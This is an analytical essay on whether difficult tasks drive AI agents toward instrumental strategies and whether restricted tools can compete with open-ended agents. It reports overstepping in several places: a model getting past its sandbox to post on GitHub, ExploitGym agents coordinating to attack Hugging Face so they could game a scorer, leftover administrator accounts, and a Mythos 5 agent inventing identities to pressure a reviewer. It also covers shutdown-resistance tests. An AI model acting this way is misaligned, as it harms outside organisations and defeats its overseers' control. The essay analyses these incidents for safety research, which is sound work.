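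Suppose a general agent has to find a new kind of antibiotic. It proposes compounds, books time on laboratory machines and decides what to test next, and a second laboratory checks the result. It has a budget of 200 machine hours and can ask for more. It could also take another group's hours through an apparent mistake in the booking system. The researchers would make that part of the system a decoy, so that nobody lost any work. They would run an easy version of the task that needs about 100 hours and a hard version that needs about 1,000. Sometimes a supervisor would order the agent to stop before it had finished.

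If the agent took the extra hours only in the hard version, that would support the view that difficulty pushes systems towards instrumental strategies. If it took them equally often in both versions, its training would be more to blame than the task. The best result for Ngo's side would be an agent that made the discovery in the hard version, asked for the extra hours, and stopped when told to. The researchers would also need to check that it noticed the booking mistake and didn't recognise the decoy. Otherwise, its good behaviour would again show only that it lacked an opportunity or knew it was being watched.

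## What general agents have done on hard tasks

The antibiotic experiment needs an agent that can work alone for days, and developers now have such agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

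Soares predicted that models able to do longer tasks would also pursue their targets more stubbornly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, likewise argues that longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative. Soares's prediction concerns what a model does when something blocks it, which time horizons can't test because they count only successes. A model could reach a 16-hour time horizon through skill, without ever having to get around a restriction.

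### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI saw a change of this kind in the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model often worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, OpenAI gave it a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's rules were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox, and posted the results on GitHub.

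The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it treated the sandbox as an obstacle. Forgetting may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs and that training them to remember improved their behavior. The case supports Soares's claim about persistence and gives some support to the last of the four steps, since the model used a method its overseers had tried to rule out. But it gained access to finish one job, and OpenAI describes no attempt to keep that access afterwards.

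### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, some with enough budget to run for days, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

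*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate despite their sandboxes and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

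Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is unusable in 30 to 40 per cent of them, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because an agent that solves its task stops working, while one that can't has more time to find the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join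 the discussions.

### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Early accounts assumed that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for these in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions.

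METR's evidence includes an AI-generated classification of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining shared computers or credentials. The main motive was to understand the scorer for roughly 60 agents and to find solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. METR didn't check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Either way, the agents wanted Hugging Face's data because they thought it would help with ExploitGym.

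Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have submitted those flags and received full marks without the attack. The attack therefore began with an error in the agents' world models. If they had understood the test better, they would have had much less reason to attack, although they would still have cheated.

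The agents sought internet access, credentials, other people's computers and allies, each of which could help with many different goals. This is strong evidence that a broad search can find instrumental strategies and that current agents sometimes adopt them. But it is poor evidence that solving hard problems requires such a search, because many of the tasks had no legitimate solution.

An impossible task is a special case of a hard one. In the earlier inequality for when taking resources is worthwhile, p is zero if the agent has no chance of succeeding by permitted means. The agent then has reason to try other means even if they have only a small chance of working, unless the downsides or its other goals outweigh that chance. An agent that expects permitted means to work half the time has much more to lose by trying others.

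### Why they joined

The simplest explanation is that the agents were searching for any way to pass. In a discussion of one investigator's essay, first published on Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing an evaluator can all become useful to a system trying very hard to complete a task. This explanation fits the motives METR found and doesn't require a hidden desire for power.

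But the agents also did things that can't be explained as a search for the best way to pass their own tasks. Some risked or abandoned their tasks to collect information for the others. One with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after other agents pressed it to. Another hesitated over a promise to sacrifice its task but apparently decided to keep the promise, reasoning that the result had high value to many agents. If each agent had cared only about its own score, most would have let another agent take the risk.

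Training could explain this better. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels. The internal model had also trained during a period when agents already had an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's review shows that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploring forbidden parts of the system. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

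Training of this kind doesn't rule out search, because it can teach a system to search beyond the means it is allowed to use. But it does affect what the incident shows about difficulty. The agents may have broken rules because their tasks were impossible, because rewards had taught them to explore whenever a tool failed, or both. Researchers would need to give the same tasks to models with different training to separate these explanations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, but that this question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

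Misread instructions explain less here than in the GitHub case, because the agents discussed the rule about the intended flaw at length, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems by more than 99 per cent. The tasks stayed just as hard, so difficulty alone did not determine what the models did. This supports Thorstad's distinction between finding a useful strategy and adopting it. The tests don't show that the same instructions would restrain agents as well during a longer run, or when hundreds of agents urge each other on.

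The same quotation suggests that agents imitated each other. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Training data about hackers and rogue AIs may also have influenced them, since Tice and colleagues found that training on text about AI changes how models behave. Neither form of imitation explains why stuck agents began looking for ways round the rules. The hacking theme of ExploitGym doesn't explain it either, because in May an agent with a spreadsheet task had already tried to break through to the internet when it couldn't reach the files it needed.

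Some agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But in its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone.

METR's conclusions have limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says any unexplained removals did not affect its conclusions. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. METR warns that the model sometimes accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

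### Access, lasting power and survival

METR's classification listed seven motives, none of which was staying in operation, and some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive for survival. It can still fit Bostrom's argument, because an agent whose own success looks impossible may serve another goal better by stopping. But then whether an agent seeks survival depends on its situation, and this can't be assumed for every capable agent.

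The agent that started the main message board acted to preserve its project, but METR does not report that it tried to preserve itself by extending its own run. When a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget appeared, the first agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. Other agents backed up their notes in case their computers reset, which protected information useful to the group.

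Some of the access that agents gained outlasted the task that prompted it. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI service and created a lasting account. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of that service with material that other agents had left behind. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

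This resembles what Drexler called a tropism. Agents working on separate tasks left access that others could use, and the group became more powerful without any agent having to plan for lasting control. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that capable agents will take resources than that they will seek to keep power or survive. Either way, a developer trying to remove the agents would have to deal with the leftover access.

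### Runs at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026).

PBS reports that the models were told to break into another machine and retrieve a flag. They were also told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place but removed its usual monitoring and filters. The false description explains these cases well, because the models were doing the kind of work they had been told to do, on systems they had been told were part of a simulation. The incidents show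 the danger of relying on an agent's beliefs about its situation, but they give little support to the idea that difficult tasks make agents seek power.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs in late July 2026, in which seven models with open internet access tried to solve a hacking challenge. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs.

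Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the person responsible for approving changes. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to leave its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

AISI thinks difficulty contributed. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so an impossible task can't fully explain the behavior. Nobody had told the agents not to target people on the internet, and AISI couldn't establish when they knew their actions were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*,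 the model also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets.

Deceiving a reviewer to get code approved is an instrumental strategy, and AISI's runs provide evidence that agents find and adopt such strategies without any instruction to deceive. Models also differed widely on the same challenge. With so few runs, it is unclear whether Mythos 5's greater persistence, its training or its ability to think of more options caused these differences.

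The shares from these tests aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They also aren't comparable with each other, because Anthropic counted break-ins among runs that could have reached the internet, while AISI counted any unauthorised action in one challenge. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched. If it launched 20,000, about 6 per cent used the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. The rest may also have broken the rules, since METR found signs of many other attempts to cheat.

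### Shutdown tests

Controlled tests give more direct evidence on survival. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Palisade had instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but some disabled it and carried on. In an early set of 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini did so 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. In later tests with other models and wordings, the highest rate was 97 per cent.

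In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The models they tested always complied when told that allowing the shutdown took priority. This is good evidence that much of the resistance in the original test came from the conflict. Palisade later used its own clearer instructions and found much less resistance, though some models still interfered. They also resisted more when the prompt said that they would never run again.

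The last result could reflect a preference for continuing to exist, or imitation of the many stories in which a machine fights to survive. Palisade also suggested that training on mathematics and programming may reward models for getting past obstacles. The tests show that some models will treat an overseer's order as an obstacle to a small task, which supports the doubtful last step in Soares's argument. They don't show that difficulty causes shutdown resistance, because the problems were easy. Some agents gave up their runs during the Hugging Face incident, so the opposite can also happen.

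### Instrumental goals and incoherent errors

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning makes instrumental goals more common. It gave language models written scenarios that offered chances to copy themselves, gather resources or avoid shutdown, and used another model to judge the answers. Models trained to reason with heavy reinforcement learning chose instrumental strategies roughly twice as often as models trained mainly on human preferences. In one case, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself.

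The difference is consistent with reward-based training teaching models to look for powerful means. But the two groups also differed in their developers, abilities and other training, and answering a written scenario may be closer to writing fiction than to taking action. The study is modest evidence that these models find instrumental strategies more readily, and weaker evidence that they would adopt them.

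Results from 2026 complicate the picture of increasingly single-minded agents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong target or by making unpredictable mistakes. They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. They defined

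incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

Across the tasks and leading models they tested, Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 1. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

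This is evidence against the view that long tasks automatically make a system coherent. It doesn't show that models become less reliable, because incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if bias² fell from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, total error would fall from 18 to 4 while incoherence rose from 50 to 75 per cent. Most of the tasks gave models no chance to gain resources or resist an overseer.

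Several of the 2026 incidents fit both descriptions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued the same aim for days, but many had no clear idea of how the attack would help, and their main reason for it was mistaken. The model that posted to GitHub later explored other machines at OpenAI without a good reason. A system can do serious damage while pursuing a short-term goal, even if it has no consistent long-term goal.

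Communication can also make a rare mistake common. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a forbidden system. Among 1,200 separate agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent, but most of the others would never find the way in. If the agents share a message board, the first success makes the method available to all of them. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another posted instructions for repeating it, and hundreds more joined within hours.

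## Whether restricted systems can compete with open-ended agents

Even if restricted systems can do hard work, they may not be *competitive*, meaning able to do the same work at a cost, speed and quality close to those of an unrestricted system. Suppose a drug company lets its AI suggest experiments but never book them. If a rival's agent books its own experiments and finishes a year earlier, the careful company may have to change its policy or go out of business.

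People often conflate three questions: whether a restricted system can do the work at all, how much less efficient it would be than an open-ended agent, and whether law or an agreement between rivals could make that inefficiency bearable. Most arguments about "tools" and "agents" are about efficiency, although both sides sometimes present them as arguments about what is possible.

### Why waiting for people is expensive

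Karnofsky described a tool as software that works out which action would score best and shows the answer to its user. An agent works out the same answer and acts on it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore.

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects agents to outcompete restricted systems because agents don't have to wait for people, and because they learn better by choosing their own computations and data.

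Waiting for a person's approval becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to decide and a person takes one minute to approve the decision. Removing the person makes the process only 11 per cent faster. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it decides in about five seconds, and removing the person makes the process about 12 times as fast. The person may also stop adding anything useful. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team made a mistake.

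This is a good argument that requiring human approval is a disadvantage wherever speed matters. But it is about who carries out a plan, and a firm can remove the approval step without letting the system search a wider range of plans. Google's job-scheduling formula, for example, acts without human approval but can only rank machines.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considers the second reason more important. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from tests at random doses, it needs roughly 1,000 of them. If it can choose each dose, it can test the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and so on, which takes ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Gwern finds similar gains when a network chooses which parts of an input to study, how long to compute, which examples to train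 on and how to design other networks. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) likewise calls agency core to how AI systems can become more intelligent, and warns that the features that make agency useful also make it risky.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not learned this, since they could have submitted the flags they already had instead.

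Most of Gwern's examples involve narrow choices. A network that picks the next photograph to label chooses from a collection somebody gave it, and AlphaGo's self-play explored only legal moves. A broader range of actions helps when the most useful data has to come from the world, as when a drug-design system can order its own experiments. Gwern's second reason therefore shows that forbidding an AI to make any choices would substantially weaken it, but not how much limiting those choices to one task would.

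### Would a tool propose to become an agent?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Its owner might ask for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources, which include the tool. The tool may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and follow its advice.

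A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that never stops. Another participant answered that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can turn the tool into an agent. A third gave a more ordinary example of a machine with one module for today's problem and another for a different kind. When its owner asks for the cheapest solution, the machine sells the second module on eBay because nobody has told it that the owner may need that module tomorrow.

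Armstrong's argument requires the tool to include itself among the resources its plans can use, which planners like Holtman's would not do. It also requires the owner to accept the plan. In practice, programmers readily began putting language models into loops that act on the models' answers, even though no model had to propose this first.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2022) argues in *Why agents are powerful* that people with good tools might still lose to agents. On his account, an agent gathers knowledge, money and power, uses them to gather more, and eventually uses them to pursue its goal. Better tools don't give people a lasting lead, because agents can use the same tools. He compares agents to motor vehicles, which suit most journeys better than a purpose-built conveyor belt. A rider's strength helps to steer a dirt bike, but a passenger in a more powerful vehicle only adds weight, and he expects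 people working alongside advanced agents to become a similar burden.

Kokotajlo's argument, unlike Gwern's, favours open-ended agents, because he thinks they win by gathering many kinds of resources. He calls his theory a beta version at best and says he has offered nothing like a proof. The theory assumes that AI can do every part of the work better than a person, and it may be wrong about work that rarely changes. Factories still use conveyor belts, and oil companies still use pipelines, because the route stays the same.

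### Specialised tools and bounded services

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern that tools and agents have different uses more than they compete. He expects people to build agents and doesn't insist that a person always be in the loop. But he thinks training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a hard way of turning computation into intelligence to improve on. He described GPT-3.5 as a predictor that a light "adapter" turned into a chatbot, and estimated that training the predictor took 99.9 per cent of the computation used to build it.

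If Barak is right, a system doesn't need to be an agent to become intelligent, which answers much of Gwern's second reason. But Barak's figure is old, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning. His account is also less reassuring about safety than about cost, because if a light adapter is all that separates a predictor from an agent, almost anybody with the predictor can afford to turn it into an agent.

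In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task based on the ones humans use. He says translating a text and classifying a protein don't seem to require planning with a broad model of the world, while selling a product, running experiments and pursuing a political aim seem to benefit from it a great deal. He considers this benefit the main reason to expect AI systems that plan with an understanding of power, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that systems without this kind of planning could do such tasks equally well.

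Developers might build planners even for tasks that don't need them, because training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs may be cheaper than building a separate system for each. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. People would make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

He also describes how several limited systems could do a chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs. People could fill some of these roles, but he expects pressure to replace them as the other parts get faster. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* says that parts built separately will probably work less well together than parts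 that developed together, but that it is hard to say how much less.

Contrary to Gwern, Drexler argues that bounded services will win economically despite the benefits of agency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes rather than debates the importance of concerns about agents. So he can be right that the work doesn't require open-ended agents even if people build them anyway. Bounded systems such as AlphaEvolve and MAKER have done hard work, which supports Drexler on what such systems can do. They are weaker evidence on cost, because people first had to find problems that suited them.

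### RAND's two worlds

For the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled how much an economy might lose by using AI only as a tool. In "Tool World", output depends on human workers:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers:

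Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of workers each can replace, from 1 to 10. If agents double the effective workforce and nothing else changes, output rises by 57 per cent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57). Agents also work as researchers, which raises A, while AI in Tool World only makes human researchers more productive.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045. Average growth was 5.8 per cent a year in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World, and by 2045 the Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large on average. A few runs with explosive growth raised the averages, and the median gap in growth was smaller, at 2.6 percentage points. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs. Gains were largest when agents made up over 90 per cent of researchers and much smaller when the workforce was mixed.

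These figures depend on Sytsma's generous assumptions that developers have made agents safe, that the economy adjusts without disruption, and that agents are at least as productive as people and can replace them perfectly. He calls the gap unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as an economy held back by human population growth. The model therefore can't show whether restricted systems could do the work. It also leaves out bounded services that act without approval, so it estimates the economic cost of keeping people essential more than the cost of limiting an AI's plans.

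Even with these assumptions, Sytsma finds that safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual output, depending on how cautious the planner is, would justify choosing Tool World until 2045. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of output, lowering its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points would be enough. He warns that the cost of choosing Tool World could rise a lot after 2045 as the gap in growth compounds.

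### What firms buy and what they allow

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that laboratories are making AI systems more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense. Later products fit that description. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November for complex professional projects such as building financial models. OpenAI also advertised that the model's documents followed users' directions more closely.

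Firms that buy agents often restrict them. A November PYMNTS study of large American companies found that 89 per cent used agents, but only 20 per cent would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, found more delegation, with 41 per cent of organisations letting agents make or approve important business decisions and 19 per cent letting them sign and carry out contracts.

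Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies. More than half said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Many firms may want an AI that acts by itself within defined rules, which is neither Karnofsky's tool nor an open-ended agent.

Organisations' trust in AI agents has not always risen with their use of them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, June 2026) reported that the use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, while most organisations still limited their autonomy. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of firms with autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks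 alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. Because the drop was so large for a single month, it may partly reflect differences in which firms answered each survey.

Restrictions slow firms down. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of respondents had seen governance, risk or compliance delay action by AI. The figure doesn't show how long the delays were or what they prevented. EY found that 54 per cent of organisations able to monitor most of their agents and to detect and recover from errors were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, against 33 per cent of the others. EY warns that this is only a correlation, but good controls could plausibly make a firm more willing to delegate.

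These surveys provide evidence about cost and trust, but they can't settle whether restricted systems could do the hardest work. The laboratories' own research is better evidence on that question. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The agents still depend on human help, although less than before.

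### What unrestricted agents cost their makers

Unrestricted agents also have drawbacks. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Anthropic also announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

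OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later.

A customer who wants a financial model gains nothing from an agent that oversteps its instructions, so restraint can be part of the product's quality. But OpenAI's loss of weeks of training and part of a sales season doesn't show that restricted systems would have won, since the company was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Training without internet access is a real restriction on a leading developer's agents, but the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show how much that restriction reduces performance.

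The most direct way to measure how much a limit hurts performance is to run similar systems with and without it. The results depend heavily on what the limit removes. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without look-ahead, and Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 with limited memory. But filtering out text about biological weapons left language models' other abilities intact, and the MONA agent's programs worked better than the ordinary agent's. In these cases, limits on thinking and memory hurt performance badly, while limits aimed at a dangerous subject or a way of cheating did little harm or even helped. These were short or narrow tasks, so the same limits might hurt performance more in a year-long drug project.

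### Who pays

A firm may also choose an unrestricted agent because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose the agent saves the firm $1 million a year but has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing an incident that costs the firm $50 million and everybody else $100 million. The firm's expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it uses the agent, even though the total expected loss of $1.5 million exceeds the savings. A law that made the firm pay for all the harm would change its decision without banning the agent. The problem is real, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

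A law can also impose the same cost on every competitor. Airlines pay pilots to watch over autopilots, and no airline loses business by doing so if its rivals must do it too. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects that the pressure to use them will remain.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling an AI system's agency directly, separately from its intelligence. If the two are separate, a regulator could limit agency without reducing intelligence. If Gwern is right that agency helps a system learn, limiting it would also make the system somewhat less intelligent, and the law would have to make that larger loss bearable.

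An agreement between countries would be harder to keep. Sytsma's model has no rival countries, but it gives an idea of how tempting it would be to break such an agreement. The median estimate is that reaching self-replicating agents one year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of annual output. The estimate again assumes the agents are safe, so a government that doubts their safety has less reason to cheat. Inspectors would also need a limit they can check. They could check whether a training centre is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model's search has included a forbidden plan.
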